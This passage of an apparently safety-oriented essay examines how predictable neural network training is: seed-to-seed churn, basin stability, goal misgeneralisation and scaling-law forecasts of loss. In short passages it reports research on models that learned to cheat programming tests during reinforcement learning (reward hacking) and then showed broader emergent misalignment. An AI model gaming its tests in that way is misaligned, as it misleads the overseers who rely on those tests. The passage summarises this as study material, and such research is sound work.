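The contrast was largest for BERT, which they fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Churn averaged 27% at a nearly optimal learning rate and 0.1% at a rate 500 times smaller. Part of the agreement at the lower rate may be uninteresting, because weights change less at such a low rate and the two copies may have learned less. The 27% figure is also less alarming than it looks, because some of these models must have been fairly poor classifiers. When two classifiers disagree on a question with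 two possible answers, one of them is wrong, so their average error must have been at least 13.5%.

Averaging predictions, like lowering the learning rate, can make results more reproducible. Summers and Dinneen averaged the predictions of five snapshots from a single run, which reduced disagreement from 10.7% to 6.1% without extra training.

### Whether late disturbances still matter

Kwok and colleagues found that training runs become steadily more robust to disturbances, until only large ones move them to another basin. Ly and Gong agree that sensitivity falls during training but argue that it never reaches zero, because a riddled basin has holes arbitrarily close to its attractor. They cite Summers and Dinneen's finding that randomness late in training still affects the final network.

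Much of the disagreement comes from how each study defines a different result. Kwok and colleagues looked for a barrier in the loss, whereas Ly and Gong recorded which units had vanished and how often predictions differed. Two networks can have different vanished units and give different predictions on a few per cent of images without a noticeable barrier between them. Summers and Dinneen's result is therefore compatible with the basin being determined early in training, and isn't strong evidence for riddling.

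The learning rate probably matters too. In Kwok and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, it fell steadily after the warm-up. The theory of riddled basins describes what happens when the update rule stays the same for an unlimited time. Ly and Gong found in their experiments that sensitivity nearly disappears when the learning rate is low enough, so a run with a falling rate might begin in a riddled regime and leave it before the end.

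Kwok and colleagues' experiments can't rule out rare holes, however, because they averaged over three runs per setting. If one late disturbance in a hundred changed the basin, three runs would miss it 97% of the time. A change that rare would hardly matter to a forecaster. Their study is the better guide to when a run's basin becomes fixed, because they disturbed runs at many different times. Ly and Gong varied the precision of the starting weights over a much wider range, so their study is more useful for judging whether more precision would help.

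### What 2.9% churn leaves unchanged

Ly and Gong's VGG-12 networks had an average test accuracy of 97.6%, typically varying by half a percentage point. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so each network misclassified about 240, and two networks with 2.9% churn disagreed on about 290. Both were therefore right on at least 9,600 images. Anyone who had trained one of these networks could forecast another's accuracy very well, and its answer on a randomly chosen image with 97% reliability.

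In this example, the exact learned function is unpredictable, but most of it is the same in every run. The runs may differ mainly on badly written digits, where small random differences in training could determine which of two plausible answers the model gives.

Churn doesn't show whether two networks have the same goal. The cart that follows yellow objects and the cart that heads for loading doors would behave identically in every warehouse with a yellow door, so their churn there would be zero. Conversely, two carts could take different routes in 3% of warehouses while both were heading for the loading door. To find out whether a small disturbance can change a goal, one would have to disturb the training and then test both copies in a warehouse with a grey door. These four studies measured classification and a few language tasks instead. (Comparisons of runs with independent seeds have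 sometimes included such unusual test inputs.)

### Sensitivity and the cost of computing the answer

Ly and Gong draw a much stronger conclusion from riddling. They argue that it is undecidable which network training will produce, meaning that there is no algorithm that answers correctly for almost all starting weights. They also argue that one has to follow the run to its end. Their argument applies to an idealised process with infinitely precise weights and no time limit. A real run has weights with finitely many digits and stops after a fixed number of steps, so carrying it out always gives the answer. The argument also doesn't show that a method using much less compute than training would usually be wrong about a coarse property such as accuracy.

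More generally, a process can be very sensitive to small changes and still have a shortcut for computing its result. For example, suppose a process starts with a fraction between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole-number part. Any error in the starting number doubles at each step, so an error of one part in a billion makes the answer useless after about 30 steps. But if the starting number is exactly p/q, the result after T steps is a fraction over q whose numerator is the remainder from dividing 2ᵀ × p by q. For a trillion steps, a computer can find this remainder with about 40 squarings and at most a similar number of other multiplications.

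A system can also be insensitive to small disturbances and still have no fast shortcut for predicting what it will do. Digital computers are very insensitive to them, because their circuits restore every slightly wrong voltage to a 0 or 1. Yet they can run any program, including those that the time hierarchy theorem shows have no fast shortcut.

Sensitivity does affect how well one can divide a calculation among many processors. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, studied processes in which each state depends on the previous one, and they mention iterative optimisation as an example. They call a process predictable if small disturbances shrink over time. The test is the largest Lyapunov exponent,

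λ = the limit of (1/T) × log ‖J_T × … × J₂ × J₁‖ as T grows

where the matrix J_t describes how the state after step t responds to a small change in the state before it. If λ is negative, disturbances die out. If it is positive, they grow exponentially, and a prediction from an initial error δ stays within a tolerance Δ for only about (1/λ) × log(Δ/δ) steps. With λ = 0.1, knowing the starting state a million times more precisely adds only about 138 steps. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a guide to methods of this kind, uses the same definition.

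The method that Gonzalez and colleagues analyse starts by guessing all T states at once. It then checks how far each guess is from what the update rule produces from the previous guess, and corrects all the guesses together. With enough processors, each round of corrections takes time proportional to log T. Gonzalez and colleagues proved that predictable processes need so few rounds that the total time grows no faster than (log T)². For chaotic processes, the guesses usually improve too slowly for the method to be useful, because a sequence of guesses can satisfy the update rule almost perfectly at every step and still be far from the true path.

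Their proof requires the shrinking to occur at the same rate from every possible state. A digital computer doesn't meet this condition, because it erases small voltage errors but keeps a flipped bit, so the result doesn't contradict the belief that some calculations are inherently sequential. Training doesn't seem to meet the condition either. Even in Kwok and colleagues' most stable fine-tuning runs, tiny disturbances grew into large differences in the weights.

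If adapted to training, the method would save elapsed time rather than operations. Its basic form uses a matrix at every step with a row and a column for each weight, so for 70 billion weights each matrix would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries. Some approximations need less computation, but they also repeat work over the whole sequence in each round. A developer who only wants the exact result of a sensitive run can fix the seed, switch off the sources of hardware noise, and carry out the run. Summers and Dinneen report that removing this noise in one widely used software library slows training by about 15%.

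### Forecasting partway through a run

If the basin no longer depends on the remaining data order after some early point in training, a developer could make a different kind of forecast by pausing there, finishing one copy with little compute, and studying it before deciding whether to continue. The developer might finish the copy by using less data and lowering the learning rate quickly.

The 70-billion-parameter run would cost about 12 million dollars at the assumed rental price, so pausing after 3% means spending about 360,000 dollars first, and pausing after 20% means spending 2.4 million. Both amounts are much more than a thousandth of the budget. But if the developer decides to continue, the main run can resume from the same weights, so the forecast adds only the cost of the cheaply finished copy.

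Nobody has shown that a copy finished this way would end up in the same basin as the full run. Frankle and colleagues changed only the data order and the random alterations of the images. Kwok and colleagues found that, later in training, stability depends on the direction of the disturbance as well as its size, so robustness to a new data order doesn't guarantee robustness to a shorter schedule. It is also unclear when a large language model would stabilise during pre-training. Frankle and colleagues' networks took longer to stabilise on ImageNet than on smaller images, and five image classifiers are too few to extrapolate from.

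Networks in the same basin may also have different goals. Before relying on a forecast of the basin, a safety team would have to train several copies to completion from the same point in the run and check that they behave alike on unusual inputs, such as a warehouse with a grey door.

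## What repeated training runs share and where they differ

Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit of a starting weight can alter a tenth of a network's predictions, so it seems unlikely that every prediction can be forecast with much less computation than training takes. It may still be possible to forecast the probability of each training outcome across random seeds, much as a weather service can use past Junes to estimate the chance of rain on a particular day next June. To estimate these probabilities, researchers train the same design many times and change only the seed.

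### Accuracy barely depends on the seed

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 runs at each training length. After 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

Even this small spread was mostly luck with the particular test images. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and picked the quarter of the runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, these runs were only 0.02 points better than average.

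The runs' errors on different images were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks got one image right and 60.7% got another right. If these successes were independent, 22.0% of the networks should get both right, and 21.8% did. A network's test accuracy therefore varies like the average of many biased coin tosses:

variance = (1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)]

Here n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. Jordan estimated that the variance would be 20 times smaller on an unlimited supply of similar images, for a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. One run is therefore enough to forecast the accuracy of the next. The result fails when fine-tuning is unstable or the test images differ in kind from the training images.

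van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did something similar for language models. At each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, they trained models with nine new seeds and added them to the one run that already existed. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds of the same size, but the individual answers were not. The models' agreement beyond chance (Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance) was about 0.5. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, this means that they agree on about 62% of questions.

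Two of the fifty runs, both among the ten largest models, were outliers with sudden rises in loss and unusually low final scores. Their weights had begun to develop abnormally long before their scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues could detect this with a statistical model fitted to smaller networks, but reliably predicting the final score required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. They also fitted their regression to only ten runs, two of them outliers, so it is weak evidence that the method would work on new runs.

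Larger models may vary less between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then, except for the smaller ones, slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase. The models also converged sooner on common words than on rare ones.

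### Equal scores with different behaviour

The outcome depends much more on the seed when the training data are consistent with more than one answer. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs all began with the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the data order and the starting weights of a small final classifier.

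On the standard test, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a diagnostic test with sentences where common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. A model using it would conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

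Most of the variation was in one of the test's six main categories, and the models were reasonably consistent on the other five. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) extends the finding beyond language. In medical imaging, computer vision and health records, changing arbitrary choices such as the seed altered behaviour on special tests, while standard performance stayed the same.

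*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later analyzed McCoy and colleagues' models and found that the models that used grammar and those that used word overlap lay in separate basins. In this case, a forecaster who knew a model's basin would have known which strategy it used.

### Outcomes with two peaks

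Sometimes the runs fall into two groups with few in between. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They used 200 seeds at each model size. The smallest models all failed, but above a certain size some runs learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others didn't.

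This can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size, while the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually. Someone who trained one model per size might see a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error.

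They also studied Qwen2.5, a family of pre-trained language models. They reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and each time continued training on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one of which couldn't produce answers in the right format. The distribution of training loss across the versions had a single smooth peak, so the split wasn't visible in the loss. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently learned the format from the same mix. The 80 versions shared most of their starting weights, so this experiment doesn't show how much full pre-training runs would differ.

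In the experiment most relevant to goals, Zhao and colleagues studied how models form English questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "the dog that can bark has eaten" becomes "has the dog that can bark eaten?" A model could instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb, which gives "can the dog that bark has eaten?" The models were trained on questions for which both rules gave the same answer, then tested on questions for which the rules differed. With one mixture of training sentences, three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100% by following the correct rule, while some scored 0% by following the other. Someone who had trained only three-layer models would have predicted a score typical of neither group of six-layer models.

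### Goals that differ between seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment much like the warehouse cart example. They trained agents that differed only in their random seed to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then offered them a choice between two new objects. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents went for the gem, as if they had learned to seek yellow things. But when the line was green instead of red, many chose the line and others still chose the gem.

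Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of this to the way the network receives images, as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on the red channel can't see a green line on a black background and goes for the gem instead. On black backgrounds, agents choosing between a red and a green line split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. Predicting only whether the agents would learn colour or shape would have missed which colour channel they relied on.

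Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and looked for unusual behaviour across 11 tests. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. The frequency of 1 in 512 is only a rough estimate of how likely a run is to produce such an agent, partly because the researchers searched many measurements for oddities. Each run took about 40 GPU minutes, so all 512 took about 340 GPU hours. The researchers consider such experiments infeasible on the most advanced models.

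For language models, the evidence mainly concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and found that only two showed the effect consistently across seeds.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks where they could cheat to pass the tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports two runs of the same recipe, with different seeds, for a 7-billion-parameter model. On one misalignment test, Frame Colleague, the misalignment rate was 65% for one seed and 39% for the other. The average rates across all the misalignment tests were much closer,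 at 12.8% and 10.0%. Two runs are too few to show how results are distributed across seeds, and the team picked the checkpoints by hand, which may account for part of the difference.

Some evidence also suggests that misalignment doesn't depend much on chance details of training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports an attempt to get a better-aligned result from a narrow fine-tuning by changing the learning schedule. None of the strong runs had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss, though a limited search over schedules could miss a rare outcome.

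Repeated runs can also vary much more in one trait than in another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tunings of a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. All three resulting models reasoned entirely in Greek, at an average length of 132 to 152 words. But the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, so how predictable this training is depends on the trait.

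### Estimating the probabilities without SGD

If theory could supply these probabilities, nobody would need to train hundreds of networks. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested one way to do this. For a set of training data S, they compared two probabilities for each function f that fits S perfectly:

- P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD ends at f;
- P_B(f|S), the probability of getting f by drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit S.

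The second is a Bayesian probability. The random draws define the prior, and keeping only the networks that fit the data gives the posterior. If the two probabilities match, the outcome depends mainly on the architecture and data, and the path SGD takes matters little.

Mingard and colleagues identified each function by its outputs on a small test set so that they could count functions. With 100 images and two possible labels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. They estimated P_SGD by training between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counting how often each function appeared.

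Mingard and colleagues couldn't estimate P_B by drawing weights at random. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) points out that a random two-class function fits n training labels with probability 1/2ⁿ. That is about one in a million for 20 examples, and Mingard and colleagues typically used 10,000. Real networks aren't purely random functions, but direct sampling would still be infeasible.

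They used a result about very wide networks instead. When the weights of such a network are drawn at random, its outputs approximately form a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs on any set of images approximately follow a joint normal distribution. A formula gives the correlation between the outputs for any two images. One can then calculate the distribution of outputs on the test images, given that the outputs on the training images are close to their labels. Each draw from this distribution gives a number for every test image, and the sign of that number gives the predicted label.

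In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and compared a million SGD runs with a million draws from the Gaussian process. The 913 functions found by both methods accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the draws. For the most common functions, the two methods' probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method.

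This forecast approximates the distribution over a million training runs using less compute than one run. Its main calculation uses a 10,000 × 10,000 table of correlations and needs about 10,000³/3, or 3.3 × 10¹¹, operations. Training the network, which has about 1.85 million weights, takes a similar number of operations for three passes through the data. But the number of operations in the forecast grows with the cube of the number of examples. Treating each of 15 trillion tokens as an example would require about 10³⁹ operations, over 100 trillion times as many as the 70-billion-parameter training run.

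The tasks were also easy. Besides digits, the networks sorted clothing images into two groups, film reviews into positive and negative, and radar measurements into two classes. On the digits, they misclassified fewer than 2% of images on average, so the common functions differed only on a few hard images. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, as Jordan did later. Much of the match may therefore come from both methods tending to misclassify the same images. The test images also resembled the training images, so the match doesn't show that the method could predict behaviour like that in McCoy and colleagues' diagnostic test.

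Later work is mixed on whether random sampling resembles gradient descent. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model, randomly sampled solutions generalise worse as width increases and better as depth increases. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that in binary networks the advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. This second result is encouraging for large data sets, but it concerns accuracy, and two methods can be equally accurate while learning different rules.

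### The cost of sampling a distribution

Without a theory, one has to estimate an outcome's probability by counting how often it occurs over repeated runs. If an outcome has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, one needs 0.99ⁿ < 0.05, which takes 299 runs without an occurrence. At the earlier estimate of $12 million per run for the 70-billion-parameter model, 299 runs would cost about $3.6 billion.

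| Aim, at 95% confidence | Full runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the probability is below 10% | 29, all clean | $350 million |
| Show that it is below 1% | 299, all clean | $3.6 billion |
| Show that it is below 0.1% | 2,995, all clean | $36 billion |
| Estimate a probability near 30% to within 5 points | about 320 | $3.9 billion |

These figures assume that the developer can recognise the outcome whenever it occurs. If a test for a bad goal missed half the cases, the developer would need about 600 clean runs to bound the goal's probability at 1%.

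Comparing two training recipes can also take many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, when scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 seeds and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 99. Few misalignment studies have that many. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), for example, had four or five runs per condition, and warns that pooling repeated tests of the same runs can understate the variation between runs.

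Sampling at full size therefore can't save compute, since even two runs use more than the one the developer wants to predict. Sampling small models can use less, but only if they are very small. Three hundred pilot runs, each with a thousandth of the main run's compute, would use 30% of its budget. To keep all 300 combined within a thousandth of that budget, each model could have only about 130 million parameters and 27 billion training tokens.

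The forecaster must then work out how the distribution changes with model size. This may be possible, because the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment. But below the minimum size for an ability, every run fails, and training more seeds at the same size would not reveal that larger models will split into two groups.

Repeating only a late stage of training can take much less compute than repeating the whole run. McCoy and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned one existing pre-trained model 100 times. This is useful to a developer who already has a pre-trained model and wants to know what fine-tuning might do to it, but it doesn't measure any variation that comes from pre-training.

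### One deployed model

A developer may deploy only one large model, and every copy of it has the same weights. If 30% of seeds give a harmful goal, either all the copies have that goal or none do. The outcomes of different seeds therefore don't average out across the copies, whereas a farmer can plan around a climate because good and bad seasons partly balance out over the years.

The probability is still useful before the run, while the developer can change the data or the design. Whether a 1% chance is acceptable depends on how much harm the model could do and how likely the developer is to catch the problem before deployment.

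After the run, the developer can test the actual network. McCoy and colleagues could tell which models relied on word overlap by using a set of diagnostic sentences. The distribution from small runs can suggest what to test for, including rare outcomes that nobody had thought of. It helps less with a goal that no available test can detect, because researchers would have missed that goal in the small runs too and underestimated its probability.

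## Forecasts of loss and other averages from cheaper runs

Jordan's 60,000 runs showed that accuracy on ordinary test images hardly depends on the seed, so one run is enough to forecast the average performance of another run of the same size. But to save compute, a forecaster has to predict a large run from much smaller ones. Developers do this with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, amount of training data or training compute.

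### Fitting a formula to small runs

*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, which tracks the loss on mathematical text for a family of open language models called Delphi, uses a common version of the formula:

L(C) = E + A × (C / 10¹⁸)^(−α)

C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute one uses, because nobody can predict every next word of a text with certainty. A is the gap between the loss and E at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and α determines how fast that gap shrinks as compute grows. The Delphi researchers fit E, A and α to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, separately for each data mixture and learning rate. They then compare the curve with runs of 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP that they left out of the fit.

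As an invented example, suppose that three pilot runs of 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP end with losses of 3.80, 3.20 and 2.78. The loss falls by 0.60 and then by 0.42, so each tenfold increase in compute leaves 70% of the gap. Falls that start at 0.60 and keep shrinking by this factor add up to 0.60 / (1 − 0.7) = 2.0, which puts the floor at 1.80. A run of 10²³ FLOP is five tenfold steps above the first pilot, so the forecast is

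1.80 + 2.0 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 2.14

Fitting a plain power law, without E, to the same three runs would give a forecast of 1.73. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a similar error in real models. A formula without a floor, fitted to five small models, underestimated the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50. Adding the floor reduced the error on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 22% to 5.9% for one set of models and to 10.2% for a set trained on deduplicated text.

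Small errors in the pilots also grow larger in the forecast. If the third pilot had ended at 2.79 instead of 2.78, the forecast would have been 2.19, so an error of 0.01 in one pilot changes the forecast by about 0.05. This is one reason developers train more than three pilots.

A second version of the formula separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

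Compute, C, is about 6 × N × D, so one can calculate the best split of a budget between model size and data. With that split, the gap is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)). Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that a is about 0.34 and b about 0.28, so ab/(a+b) is about 0.154, almost the same as in the invented example.

The formula gives an infinite loss for a model with no training data, although an untrained network's loss is finite. It also implies that a bigger model always does better, although a big model that sees a small data set many times can overfit. It suits runs that have plenty of data and use each text about once. *Predictable Scale* (2025) adds a term for the interaction between model size and data, and trained about 1,000 models to find the right form. This can take more compute than many of the forecasts made with the formula, but one fitted formula may serve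 for many later runs.

### Forecasts published in advance

The best-known early example is the forecast of GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI's 2023 technical report describes fitting a formula that includes a minimum achievable loss to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results from that run, and reports that the forecast predicted the final loss on a body of internal code very accurately. OpenAI published little about the smaller runs, so outsiders couldn't check how many runs or formulas it had tried.

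Marin, an open project that builds language models, has documented its forecasts better. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered a forecast of the largest Delphi model's final loss before training began. The run used 10²³ FLOP to train the 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

The project reports that the forecast took 300 times less compute than the run. That ratio probably compares the run with the largest pilot alone. If so, the pilots together took more than that, since the team trained several models at each budget. Ten pilots of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, for example, would still use only 3% of the main run's compute.

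An error of 0.2% also looks smaller than it is, because most of the loss is a floor that training cannot remove. In the invented example, 0.2% of the final loss is about 1.3% of the gap between that loss and the floor. But a forecaster who repeated the largest pilot's loss would be wrong by 30%, so the formula adds a lot of information.

Marin also preregistered a loss forecast for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (16 billion of 129 billion in this case). The forecast was 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*), and the finished model had a lower loss. Preregistering forecasts is valuable because someone who already knows the result can choose a formula that fits it, even without meaning to.

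### Settings that carry over to wider networks

A pilot run is a poor guide if the main run uses worse settings. The learning rate is especially hard to set, because under the usual rules the best value falls as a network gets wider, and trying many values at full size takes too much compute. Maximal update parametrisation, or muP, adjusts the learning rate and the starting weights to the width, so that settings found on a narrow network also suit a wide one.

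The recipe follows from how a unit's inputs add up as the network gets wider. A unit sums the outputs of all n units in the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows like √n. The changes that gradient descent makes to the weights all push the sum in the same direction, so their combined effect grows like n. If a developer doubles the width and keeps the same learning rate, each step changes the unit's output about twice as much.

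For networks trained with Adam, muP therefore divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the factor by which the width has grown. If 0.004 works best at a width of 256, muP gives 0.000125 at a width of 8,192. Simon and colleagues explain that if training is neither trivial nor explosive, networks can behave in only two ways as their width grows. Their internal features either stay frozen at their random starting values or keep changing as the network learns, which is the behavior muP produces.

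In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for a model with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The method doesn't require running any of the large model's training. In an interview published by Imbue, the AI company where he is a research fellow, Simon compares the method to testing a small model of a bridge. The test is informative only if the engineer knows how stresses change with size.

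muP forecasts a good setting but gives no direct information about the resulting model. Simon and colleagues point out that the theory behind muP describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the best settings stabilise at the modest widths developers use.

### Loss curves that share one shape

A scaling law gives the loss at the end of a run. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a regularity in the whole curve. They divided each run's compute by its total, and rescaled the loss like this:

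rescaled loss = (current loss − E) / (final loss − E)

When models of different sizes are each trained with the best balance of size and data, their rescaled loss curves almost coincide. If the learning rate falls over the run, the curves for different sizes differ less than those for two models of the same size trained with different random seeds. The curves no longer match when developers scale the settings badly.

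Suppose the small models' loss is 1.3 times as far above the floor halfway through training as at the end. In the earlier example, the forecast gap at the end was 0.336, so the large model's loss should be about 1.80 + 1.3 × 0.336 = 2.24 halfway through. Predicting the whole curve this way takes no compute beyond the pilots, but it requires a forecast of the final loss from a scaling law. A developer can then compare the real run with the curve and look for a fault if the loss departs from it.

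Other methods forecast the end of a run from its beginning. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave a language model, Claude Opus 5, the first 20% of the loss curve from a small training run, along with the run's configuration. Its average error on the remaining losses was 0.045, compared with 1.24 for repeating the last known value. Without the configuration, its error was 0.58, so much of the accuracy depended on knowing the configuration. The test covered one run of a single-layer model. A method that needs the first 20% of a run can save at most 80% of the compute.

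### Following the average path

Central flows describe the path of the weights themselves, after averaging out their oscillations. They grew out of a discovery about the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most steeply. During full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness usually rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value.

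The limit can be derived from a single weight w with loss ½ × S × w², where S is the sharpness. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate, so w moves away from the minimum when S is above 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a sharpness of 210, the factor is −1.1, so the weight crosses the minimum on every step and is 2.6 times as far from it after ten steps. On this loss, the oscillation would keep growing forever. In a real network, the growing oscillation pushes the other weights towards a region of lower sharpness, and the oscillation then shrinks.

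Cohen, Damian and colleagues, in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, replaced this back-and-forth with a smooth path. When one direction oscillates, the path follows

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − ½ × σ² × ∇S(w)

The first term moves the weights downhill on the loss. The second moves them towards lower sharpness, with a strength that depends on σ², the average squared size of the oscillation. σ² is set to the value that keeps the sharpness at its limit. For several full-batch optimisers, the smooth path closely matches the averaged path of real networks through training. Researchers haven't yet fully extended the method to ordinary training, which uses small batches that add randomness.

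This is a coarse description in Israeli and Goldenfeld's sense, since it discards the oscillations and follows a rule of its own. Unlike their best examples, it takes more compute than the original run, because a computer has to follow the flow in many small steps from the same starting weights, use all the data, and keep measuring the curvature. A simpler rule for the average path is useful for understanding training, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to predict the result.

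| Method | What it forecasts | Compute | Part of the real run needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | Final loss | Largest pilot 1/10,000 to 1/300 of the run in the examples above | None |
| muP | Good settings | 7% of the run in the 6.7-billion-parameter example | None |
| Loss-curve collapse | Shape of the loss curve | The same pilots | None to draw the curve |
| Language model reading a partial curve | Loss over the rest of the run | A fifth of the run, plus the language model's own use | The first fifth |
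| Central flow | Average path of the weights | More than the run | None, but it replaces the run step by step |

### Where extrapolation weakens

Even for loss, predictions can depend on how researchers fit the formula. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that a thousandfold increase in compute called for a model about 150 times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues later put the figure at about 30 times. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites Pearce and Song's finding that small-scale experiments caused discrepancies between the two studies. It also cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models.

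*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Xu, Elmatad and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias in a popular way of choosing model size, which is to train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a parabola to their losses, and pick the size at its lowest point. The method gives slightly wrong answers even on noise-free artificial data. On the published Llama 3 pilot runs, it recommends too small a model, a misallocation equivalent to 6.5% of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP budget.

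Scores on particular tasks are harder to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced much of the difficulty to multiple-choice scoring. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.015. A larger model might give the same two answers 0.03 and 0.035. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities of the specific wrong answers, which fluctuate with model size.

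Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as using different validation data, could change the trend entirely. The GPT-4 report includes a trend that reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had become worse at the task as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well.

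The pilots may also have to be closer in size to the real run. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) forecast how often a 12-billion-parameter model would solve the problems in one benchmark. The forecasts were useful only when based on models trained with at least about a hundredth of its compute. At the rental price assumed earlier, a pilot with a hundredth of the 70-billion-parameter run's compute would cost about $120,000. OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 used pilots with about a ten-thousandth of the main run's compute.

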